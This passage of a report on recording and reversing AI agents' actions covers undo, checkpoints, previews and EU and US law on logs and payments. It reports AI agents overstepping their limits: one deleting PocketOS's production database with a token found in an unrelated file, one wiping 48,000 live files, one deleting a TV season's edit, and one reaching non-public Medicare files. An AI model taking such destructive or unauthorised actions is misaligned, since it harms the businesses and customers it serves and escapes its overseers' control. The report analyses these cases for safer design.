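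Even the figure of 27 is too high for a case like the binders, because it combines reverting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these rarer still. But they chose works about persistent state and do not claim to have covered everything, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary business software, where cancellations and refunds are routine.

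Common tests for agents give developers little reason to improve this. Ding and colleagues point out that a test may score an irreversible payment as correct because it completes the task, even if the agent recorded nothing that would help to trace and repair it.

They also describe how a reversal can create new mistakes. Suppose an operator restores the purchasing agent's memory to a copy from 10:00, before it ordered the binders. The agent's memory no longer includes the order, so it may place it again. Language models tend to word a request slightly differently each time, so Alder may treat the repeat as a new order. The old copy may also contain a permission that the manager has since revoked. The remedy is to keep a record of outside effects separately from the agent's memory. When the agent reaches the same point again, the software returns the recorded result instead of resending the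 request.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder described what happened on 24 April 2026 in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent in the program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's host, Railway, and did so with one request, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held both the live database and the only backups PocketOS could reach. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

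PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The restore reversed part of the damage but created a mismatch with the payment company Stripe, which was still billing some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database.

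#### Did PocketOS get its data back?

Reports of the outcome differ. A summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", and NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) describes customers rebuilding three months of bookings. But Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the host had recovered the database and the customer was back "with all their data".

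The accounts are consistent when read in chronological order. Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. The accounts of lost bookings match the situation over that weekend. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full".

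PocketOS most likely lost access to three months of records for about three days and then got them back. The claim that "all" the data was recovered comes from the host, which had an interest in making it, though Crane's own post confirms the recovery. Neither account mentions a check of the restored records or explains what happened to the bookings that customers entered in the older copy over the weekend. The recovered database could not have contained those bookings, so somebody had to merge the two databases or enter the new bookings again. The colleague's lines in the stock list raised the same problem, but here it involved a whole company's customers.

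The conflict over the backups has a similar explanation. Crane wrote that they were deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. He does not say which copy Railway used. Either way, PocketOS could not restore the database on its own and had to wait for Railway.

Other customers got less encouraging answers. After someone deleted another customer's volume through the same interface on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, a support bot told a customer that Railway kept no hidden copies beyond the backups a customer sets up. The bot's statement is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account of off-site copies.

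The difference may be partly due to what the customers deleted. The accepted answer in docrocket-mad's thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* distinguishes losing a whole volume, as PocketOS did, from deleting data inside a running database, as in the bot's case. This doesn't fully explain why an off-site copy would be no use, and the bot may have been wrong. A customer should not count on a copy that it cannot see, test or restore.

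#### What a better record would have changed

PocketOS knew almost at once what the agent had done, and the agent wrote a detailed confession when Crane asked for an explanation, but neither helped to recover any bookings. A record that tied the deletion to its grant would have shown that the agent used a valid token with access to the whole account. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. He says Railway offered no narrower token. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. A better record could have settled that disagreement, but PocketOS would still have needed a copy of the data to reverse the deletion.

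The five extra fields would have been more useful, mainly because anyone who tried to fill them in before the deletion would have found the gaps. The entry for prior state would have been a three-month-old backup, since the newer backups were in the deleted volume. The entry for inverse action would have been empty, because the interface had no command to undo a volume deletion. The deadline would have been zero, although customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, the deletion was at best R3 (hard to recover), because the host's staff had to reverse it.

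Railway has since announced, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that every volume deletion now waits 48 hours before it becomes final. Abdelwahab adds that the host delays the deletion of backups too. Customers therefore have an inverse action and a deadline for using it, without any change to the agent. Abdelwahab also warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. He gives no figures, but the PocketOS deletion was itself an attempted repair. This is a reason to have a person or a separate program carry out the reversal.

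A 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted the host within ten minutes. It would not help if nobody noticed a Friday evening deletion until Monday. Backups can restore only the data that existed when they last ran. In July 2026 another agent mistook a live database for a test copy and wiped it, and the backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

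## What can be offered when an action cannot be undone?

The architecture firm can cancel an order for binders, but it cannot retrieve the floor plans that its agent emailed to a rival (section 6). Before such an email is sent, the firm can make a mistake less likely or easier to catch. Afterwards, it can limit the damage to the client. All these measures have drawbacks, and software that presents them as "undo" may lead people to expect a recovery that is impossible.

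### Holding an action back

Many email programs have an "undo send" button. The program holds each message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send", and the button cancels delivery during that time. It does not recall a message that has already gone out.

An agent's operator can hold messages for much longer, but this helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's emails are wrong, each wrong email costs 500 euros, and someone catches a fifth of them within an hour. Holding every email for an hour then saves an average of one euro per email (0.01 × 500 × 0.2). If an hour's delay costs more than that, the firm should send at once. The delay could easily cost more than the mistake when the email is a bid due at noon or a warning about a burst pipe. Railway's 48-hour hold on volume deletions (section 7) is probably less of a problem, because few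 customers need a volume deleted immediately.

The record of a held action must include both the time the agent submitted it and the time the program released it. If the record has only the submission time, an investigator might wrongly conclude that nobody could have stopped the email half an hour later.

The firm can also have the agent write drafts and leave a person to send them. That person sees the real message, with its recipient and attachment, and can correct it. Reviewing each message takes time, and someone who receives 80 drafts a day will probably skim them. Everyone with access to a shared mailbox can also see the drafts in it. The record should keep both the agent's draft and the version sent, so that people can tell who introduced a mistake.

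For files, the equivalent is soft deletion. The software moves a file to a bin, or marks it as deleted, and removes it permanently only after a set period. Until then, the file still takes up storage, and confidential data may remain for longer than the user expects. Soft deletion fails if the agent can empty the bin or use a command that bypasses it, as most command-line deletions do. An agent told to free up disk space has a reason to empty the bin.

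### Previews and the loss of 48,000 files

A preview, or dry run, lists what a command would do without running the command. Someone has to build it and someone has to read it, and it can mislead if it works differently from the live command.

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a case from September 2026 in which a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, and the press reports are based only on this account.

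According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the folder, it followed the junctions and deleted those files.

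The job deleted about 55,550 files when it was meant to delete only about 7,300. A preview of the total would have exposed the problem, but only if it followed the junctions as the deletion did. A preview that counted each junction as a single item would have shown roughly the expected number.

A preview can also go out of date before the command runs, so it is safer for the program to delete only the items on the approved list and to stop if any of them has changed. Tests are also risky when they run near live data. Tom's Hardware reported another case under the headline *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

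The agent told the developer promptly and plainly that it had broken something, but the deletion had also destroyed the local Git history that would normally restore the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but not recover their contents. The developer admitted having no proper copy elsewhere. The surviving list of names was like an action record without a saved copy of the earlier state (section 7).

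### Reserve first, confirm later

Some commitments can be made in two steps, a reservation and a later confirmation. A hotel may hold a room until six in the evening without charge, and a shop may have a bank set aside 180 euros on a card but collect the money only when the goods ship. The agent that arranged a site visit in section 6 could therefore reserve the train, the hotel and the surveyor, and confirm them only once it had reserved all three. If no surveyor was available, it would let the other reservations lapse and the firm would pay no cancellation fees.

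The seller bears most of the cost of a reservation, because it cannot offer the room to anyone else in the meantime. It may charge for the reservation or refuse to make one. A reservation can also expire while the agent waits for the surveyor to answer. If the hotel accepts the agent's confirmation but the train company then rejects the one for the train, the agent still has to cancel the hotel booking.

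Information is harder to split this way, because the rival either has the floor plans or does not. The nearest equivalent is to send a link and open access only after someone has checked the recipient. The record should show when the link went out, when access began and who opened the file.

When none of these measures can reduce an action's effects, the firm can still require a person to approve each action beforehand. This interrupts people and makes the agent wait, which may be unacceptable in an emergency. People also approve less carefully when software asks them often (section 5), so the firm should require approval only for actions with serious and permanent effects. The request should show the recipient and the attachment, and state that nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

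### How TaskVM presents a rollback

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that operates ordinary applications through their screens. The user specifies which facts should change and which must stay the same. TaskVM divides the agent's steps into three classes, much as Zhai and colleagues do (section 6). Ticking a box on an unsubmitted form is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is "compensatable", because a cancellation message can follow it. Deleting an account's archive is irreversible.

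When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM uses its log of completed actions to work out the steps for undoing them. It then shows a dialog that lists what it would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. It also locks irreversible items and labels them with an explanation. Yang and colleagues write that "a checkpoint is not time travel", because the software can offer only the operations that the applications support.

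Calling an action compensatable can still overstate how much can be undone. If the firm's agent had emailed the floor plans through TaskVM, the dialog might have included a cancellation message to the rival as part of the rollback, even though the rival could still read the plans. Zhai and colleagues' scheme has the same weakness. TaskVM also checks results by what is on the screen. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking page with a new date does not prove that the airline has processed a refund.

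In an automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two simpler agents had no restore command and failed all eight of their trials. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as one of these agents over the whole test. In a separate stress test, TaskVM's only failure was a rollback that a timing conflict blocked, so correct labels don't guarantee that a reversal will work.

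Yang and colleagues also had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recorded runs of an agent. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM, 17 times in all, and 13 of those uses were in tasks that had not called for it. With the chat, two people used rollback four times.

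In this study, trust rose with TaskVM, but participants did not correct the agent more successfully. By the end of the trials, 18 of 35 scored attempts had succeeded with each interface. Yang and colleagues treat this as a check that neither interface offered easier opportunities, because they had fixed the agent's behaviour in advance. Of the 37 participants, however, 18 succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both. Chance would very rarely produce such a split, so differences between the tasks may have influenced who succeeded.

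### What coding agents' checkpoints leave out

Many coding agents save checkpoints, which are copies of a project's files that the user can return to. *Checkpoints*, by the coding-agent company Workshop, compares them to a "time machine" and tells users they can always go back. Anthropic, Kiro, GitHub, Replit and IBM are more specific about the limits of their checkpoints.

| Product | Limits of a restore |
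|---|---|
| Claude Code | Leaves out files changed by shell commands, most edits by sub-agents, and files reached through certain links |
| Kiro | Leaves out changes made by MCP tools or shell commands; can erase the user's own later edits to a file |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Covers the whole workspace, so it also reverts the user's edits and deletes files created since the checkpoint |
| Replit | Removes all later changes, but reverts the database only if the user chooses this |
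| IBM Bob | Covers only changes made during its own tasks |

The gap for shell commands is the most serious, because an agent can use them to delete a folder, wipe a database or send data to a stranger. Claude Code's checkpoints would probably not have restored the 48,000 files, since such a cleanup normally runs as a shell command. The same limit applies to developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists only three editing tools whose changes the software tracks.

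The list of changes that a user reviews can have the same gap. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns users of the VS Code editor that the list leaves out changes made through terminal commands and scripts. A user could read every entry, click "Keep", and never learn that the agent had also deleted a folder with a terminal command.

GitHub's restore covers more, including changes made by shell commands, so it can also destroy a person's legitimate work, as whole-copy restoration did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests (section 7). Replit reduces this risk by letting users roll forward again. IBM asks users to confirm a restore that also removes later messages from the conversation, because they cannot undo it.

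Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic recommends continuing to use version control such as Git for permanent history, and Cursor's 2025 documentation gave the same advice. The developer in the Reddit case had Git, so the advice works only if a copy of the history is kept where the agent cannot delete it.

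### Does a promise of undo make people careless?

If people believe they can undo a mistake, they have good reason to check less. Suppose the office manager has been promised that a reviewer can recover 90 per cent of the loss from a 200-euro mistake. With the figures in section 5, reviewing actions afterwards would cost 0.61 euros per action and asking first would cost 1.30, so the manager reasonably stops asking. But if nothing can be recovered, reviewing costs 2.05 euros per action, which is more than asking first.

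Some companies present undo as a reason for users to approve fewer actions in advance. Cline tells users of its coding agent that checkpoints make automatic approval "practical", and suggests that they let the agent work and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. For ordinary edits that a checkpoint covers, checking the result afterwards may well be a better use of users' time than approving each edit beforehand.

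The TaskVM study offers little support for the argument. Participants trusted TaskVM more than the chat, but they were no more confident that they understood what the agent had done (an average of 70.4 per cent with TaskVM and 70.8 per cent with the chat). They answered all the questions correctly in 57.1 per cent of cases with TaskVM and 45.0 per cent with the chat. Only eight people gave answers that allowed a direct comparison between the interfaces, so this evidence is weak. TaskVM also shows its limits openly, so it is a poor test of what happens when software hides them.

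A direct test would be to show two groups the same dangerous command, telling one that a checkpoint covers it and the other that nobody can restore the files. If the first group approved it more often, that would support the argument. The tester study in section 5 did not make this comparison, and for now the argument is plausible but unproven.

Designers can use more accurate labels without waiting for that experiment. A button that cancels a delayed email could read "Cancel before 14:05" instead of "Undo", and one that follows up on a sent email could read "Send a correction". A rollback screen for the binders in section 7 could show that Alder will refund the order until five o'clock, that the software can remove the note from the stock list, and that nobody can recall the email to Hamburg.

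### What remains after a permanent loss

After the rival has the floor plans, the firm can still help the client. How well it can help depends partly on what the action record contains.

| Measure | What it can achieve | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The client can protect itself, for instance by changing a bid | The recipient, the exact file and the time of delivery |
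| Correction | People stop relying on false information | Everyone who received the false version |
| Payment | The client recovers a loss that has a price | The action that caused the loss, and its grant |
| Containment | The firm prevents repeats and further copies | Other actions under the same grant, and links or passwords that still work |

If an agent emails a client's confidential plans to a rival and the log contains only "email sent, 14:02", the firm may have to warn every client whose files the agent could open. If the log also records the recipient and a hash of the attachment, the firm can warn the right client within minutes. It should send a correction only to people who received the mistake, since a wider announcement could draw attention to confidential details. The correction may still miss anyone who was forwarded the email. Payment can cover the cost of new plans but cannot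 make the old ones secret again. The firm can ask the rival to delete the file, but it cannot check that every copy is gone.

#### The lost television season

Destroyed data can sometimes be replaced with new work. The Swedish channel TV4 had planned to broadcast a new season of *The Challenge* from 22 November 2026, but the finished edit disappeared from a server at the production company Mastiff. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that TV4 blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

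TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A spokesman cited a technical fault, and the programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own. Later that afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff. These accounts may be partly compatible, because giving an agent too much access would also be a human error. A record of which program and account deleted the files, and under what permission, could settle what happened, but neither company appears to have published one.

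The backup failed but the raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again. They have lost several hundred days of work, according to Aftonbladet, as cited in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* gives 2027 as the new release year. The new edit will compensate for the loss without restoring the original. Much of an edit consists of decisions about which footage to use and in what order, so a separate copy of those decisions would probably have saved a large part of the work.

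#### The Medicare files

New work cannot reverse a disclosure, so prompt notice matters more. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the material included aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's private or financial data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in parliament that show how long notice took.

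| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has noted the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline | 88 |
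| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a vague or false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August and added details later. Until the agency knew about the weakness, it could not fix it, and someone else could have exploited it. Prime minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The agency took five days after the email arrived to take the website offline, so an earlier notice would also have needed someone to read it promptly.

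OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. It evidently had records of what the agent did in June but gave no notice until someone examined them. Services Australia, acting as a second writer (section 3), then reviewed its own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Its initial finding of "no evidence" of access to patient records depended on those logs being complete (see section 4).

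OpenAI was in an unusually good position to contain the disclosure because its own agent had received the data. But the log of the run may include some of that data. Deleting the log immediately would deprive investigators of evidence of what the agent saw, while leaving it where many employees could read it would continue the disclosure. It would be better to restrict access to the log during the investigation and delete the data once nobody needs it as evidence.

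## What does the law require to be recorded, and when does it allow reversal?

No general law in the European Union or the United States appears to require a firm to record the grant of authority behind each of its agent's actions. Some laws require parts of such a record. The EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to keep logs, payment law requires banks to prove that a customer authorised a payment, and data-protection law requires firms to prove that people consented to the use of their data. Whether anyone may reverse an action is a separate legal question that depends on the kind of action.

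### Which AI systems have to keep logs?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to show the organisation using it how it operates.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and an AI system in one of these products can count as high-risk if safety depends on it. An agent that only buys office supplies falls under neither annex. If the architecture firm also used an agent to filter job applications, that agent would probably be high-risk.

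The Act sets minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list doesn't include who authorized the search.

Commentators differ over how much other systems must log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The article's wording partly supports this, since faulty delegation can create the kind of risk that the logs are meant to reveal. But legislators required only biometric systems to record the names of human checkers, which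 suggests that other systems need not always do so. Zhao argues more modestly that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. No court has had to decide the question, because the duty does not yet apply.

#### How long must the logs last?

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 18 also requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the system, not its individual actions.

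The six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the time in which many disputes can arise. A European bank customer may have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. If a firm kept all its agents' logs for only the six-month minimum, it could delete the log of a 10 January 2028 payment in July 2028, but the customer could still dispute the payment in February 2029.

The duties for Annex III uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The opening recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain that technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment did not change the articles on logs, retention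 or human oversight, but it affects whom they reach:

- A system already in use before the start date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- For some Annex I products, the European Commission may limit the duties on logging, oversight and providers' retention where product law protects people at least as well. The deployer's duty to keep logs is not on the list of duties it may limit.
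- The Commission's AI Office can order the operators it supervises directly to retain the data and documents it needs to check compliance.

The rule for existing systems could be hard to apply to agents. An operator might replace the language model behind a recruitment agent several times a year, and the amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

#### Reversing an output is not reversing its effects

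Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can decide not to use the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

An output is a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content. Suppose the firm's recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant. The office manager must be able to overturn the rejection, and if nobody has acted on it yet, overturning it solves the problem. If the agent has already emailed the applicant and someone else has signed the employment contract, the manager can still mark the rejection as wrong, but Article 14 does not cancel that contract. It also does not require the saved copy of the earlier state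 or the inverse action that a technical reversal would need (section 7).

### When has a customer authorised a payment?

Kuehlewind and Birkholz cite the EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, as an example of rules that require transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. PSD2 enforces this mainly by placing the burden of proof on the bank.

Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer consents to it in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider. The consent can cover a series of payments, so the law already allows something like a standing grant. If the payer and the provider have agreed to it, the payer can also consent after the payment, much like ratification (section 5).

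If a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 requires the provider to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. The provider's record that someone used a payment instrument, such as a card or a banking app, is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the payer authorised the payment, so a court can accept the record in one case and ask for more evidence in another. The provider needs supporting evidence to show that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

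The payment provider must refund the customer for an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects fraud and reports this to the authorities. It must return the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. This almost fully restores the account, but somebody else bears the loss.

Under EU rules, when a customer approves a remote electronic payment with strong authentication, the resulting code must be tied to the amount and the payee, and it stops working if either changes. Exceptions include small payments and payments to trusted payees.

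#### An agent that spends more than its limit

Suppose a consumer in Berlin lets a shopping agent spend up to 200 euros per order, and it spends 260. If the consumer set the limit with the bank, there is a strong argument that the consumer did not consent to the payment. If the consumer set the limit only in the agent's chat window, the bank saw valid credentials and didn't know about the limit, so it would argue that the consumer had consented. Lawyers could reasonably argue either side of the second case, and the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on it.

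PSD2 also provides a refund for some payments the customer did authorise. Article 76 applies if the payment went through the seller, the customer had not agreed to an exact amount, and the amount was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected from past spending and the terms of the contract. The customer has eight weeks to ask for the refund and may have to show that these conditions were met. A record of the agent's earlier orders would help show past spending. If every previous order cost between 40 and 60 euros, a bill for 190 euros looks unexpected even under a 200-euro limit.

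#### The American rules

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover debit cards and electronic transfers from household accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. In court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

The definition has an exception for consumers who give another person a card, code or other means of access. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the authority given. If the same rule covers agents, a consumer whose agent spends 260 dollars against a limit of 200 has no claim against the bank, even if the record clearly documents the limit.

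It is unclear whether the rule covers agents. Regulation E refers to a person, meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the company running the agent is the person who received access, or that the agent is just a tool and the consumer made the transfer, and the consumer loses either way. The consumer's best reply is probably that a bank that accepted a 200-dollar limit was never authorised to transfer more. No court appears to have decided between these arguments.

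A separate law, the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards and also treats apparent authority as enough. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone has permission. The table compares the rules for consumers.

| | EU, under PSD2 | US debit cards and transfers | US credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a payment unauthorised | The payer did not consent | Someone else started it without actual authority, and the consumer did not benefit | Someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder did not benefit |
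| Who has to prove authorisation | The provider; its record of use may not be enough | The bank | The card issuer |
| Usual deadline for a dispute | Without undue delay, and within 13 months | 60 days after the statement | 60 days after the bill, for a formal billing dispute |
| Consumer's usual share of the loss | Up to 50 euros for a lost or stolen card; all of it after fraud or gross negligence | 50 or 500 dollars for a lost or stolen card, depending on how fast the consumer reports it; more for some late reports | Up to 50 dollars |
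| When the money comes back | By the end of the next business day | After an investigation of 10 business days; a longer one usually requires a provisional credit | Within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, if the issuer accepts the dispute |

Businesses have less protection. A European firm can agree with its bank that the PSD2 rule on proof will not apply, and Regulation E covers only household accounts. For many US business transfers, a bank that followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith may treat an order as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. The architecture firm's position therefore depends largely on its contract with the bank.

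#### Has newer EU law replaced PSD2?

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these EU rules, but PSD2 still applied in early December 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. If the regulation appears in the Official Journal between mid-January and the end of March 2027, its main refund rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

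The Commission's original 2023 proposal kept the rule that a record of use may not prove authorisation. The agreed regulation keeps the refund for unauthorised payments, though Freshfields notes that providers will be able to defer it for up to 15 business days in some cases. A new right covers consumers who make a payment because a fraudster impersonated their payment provider. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains that the consumer must promptly tell the provider and the police, and that a provider alleging fraud or gross negligence by the consumer must prove it. The right concerns manipulated consumers, so it may not help someone whose agent acted on a fake message the person never saw.

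Banks will also have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given to outside payment and data services. The April text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires banks to let licensed payment-initiation services set up and revoke standing payment orders for customers. If an agent's operator became such a service, the dashboard would list the permissions the customer had given it, and the operator would not control that list. Withdrawing a permission would not reverse earlier payments.

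### What would a signed mandate change?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses the signed intent and cart mandates described in section 1. In the version Google published in September 2025, an intent mandate includes an expiry time and the agent's plain-language summary of the request. It can also list permitted sellers and require that the purchase be refundable. The seller signs the cart before the user does, which commits the seller to the goods and the price. A third document, the payment mandate, shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

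OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, from the same month, relies mostly on limits. It gives the seller a payment token that only that seller can use, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. This caps the possible loss, but the token does not contain the user's signed statement of what to buy.

Today, a dispute over a card payment often turns on whether someone used the right card and credentials. With signed mandates, the parties could also compare the purchase with the terms the user signed. The results would depend on the facts:

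- If the agent bought a non-refundable ticket when the mandate required a refundable one, the user could show the breach without relying on the agent's own log.
- If the purchase met every term, the bank would have strong evidence of consent, and the user would find it harder to get a refund than with today's records.
- If the mandate asked for "a comfortable hotel near the station", the signatures would prove the wording but not settle whether a hotel two kilometres away was near.

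A valid signature doesn't prove who was holding the phone (section 4) or that the screen displayed the terms accurately. Under PSD2, a bank could argue that a signed mandate is much more than a record of use. A customer could reply that the signing key is part of the payment instrument, so the bank still needs other evidence. The customer's argument seems at least plausible, but no court appears to have considered it.

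The protocols also do not change who bears the loss. Legislation sets the customer's rights, and the card networks' contracts divide many losses between banks and sellers. In the American case of the 260-dollar order, a signed limit might not help the consumer recover money from the bank, but it might give them a good claim against the company that runs the agent.

### Mistakes in dealing with an electronic agent

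Contract law determines whether a purchase is cancelled, so refunding the payment does not necessarily cancel it. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it.

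Section 10 allows a person to escape some mistakes. Suppose a customer orders paper through a seller's sales agent and types 400 boxes instead of 40. The customer can avoid the transaction if the sales agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error and the customer, on learning of it:

- promptly tells the seller about the error and that the customer did not mean to be bound
- takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the seller says so
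- has not used the goods or gained any benefit from them.

The seller cannot remove this right by contract, but the claim would normally fail if a screen prompted the customer to review the quantity, "400 boxes", before ordering. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep a record of what the sales agent displayed. A customer who has used ten of the boxes cannot rely on the section.

The section offers much less to someone whose own agent made the mistake, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with another party's electronic agent. If the customer's agent had typed 400, the customer would have to argue that the agent's error counted as the customer's own, which is a strained reading of the section. If that argument failed, the ordinary law of mistake would apply. Under that law, a party who alone was mistaken can usually escape the contract only in limited circumstances, such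 as when the other side had reason to know of the mistake. An order ten times larger than any previous one might give the seller such a reason.

Legal writers disagree about whether an AI agent should count as more than a tool. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White argue for applying agency law to such programs. A principal would then be bound by actions within the program's actual or apparent authority, but not by every malfunction. The official comments to the 1999 Act treat an electronic agent as a tool, but they anticipate programs that learn from experience, and they leave courts free to adapt the definition.

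The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), includes an optional rule for countries to adopt. Under this rule, a party cannot rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the other party could not reasonably have expected that action. The rule has no legal force until a country adopts it.

European consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, return the goods and get their money back, without giving a reason or proving a mistake. The exceptions include made-to-order goods and hotel bookings for specific dates. Only consumers have this right, so the architecture firm could not use it to return the binders.

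### Consent to the use of personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm needs a legal basis for using a client's personal data. The client's consent is one of several bases, and another is needing the data to carry out a contract with the client. When the office manager allows an agent to email a client's file, even a perfect record of that grant does not give the firm the client's consent or any other legal basis.

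If the firm does rely on consent, Article 7 requires it to be able to show that the person consented. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed by a clear act. In the *Orange Romania* case of 2020, a telephone company's contracts stated that customers had agreed to the storage of copies of their identity documents. The Court of Justice held that such a contract does not prove valid consent if the company ticked the consent box before the customer signed. A confirmation filled in by an agent's own software would probably not prove valid consent either.

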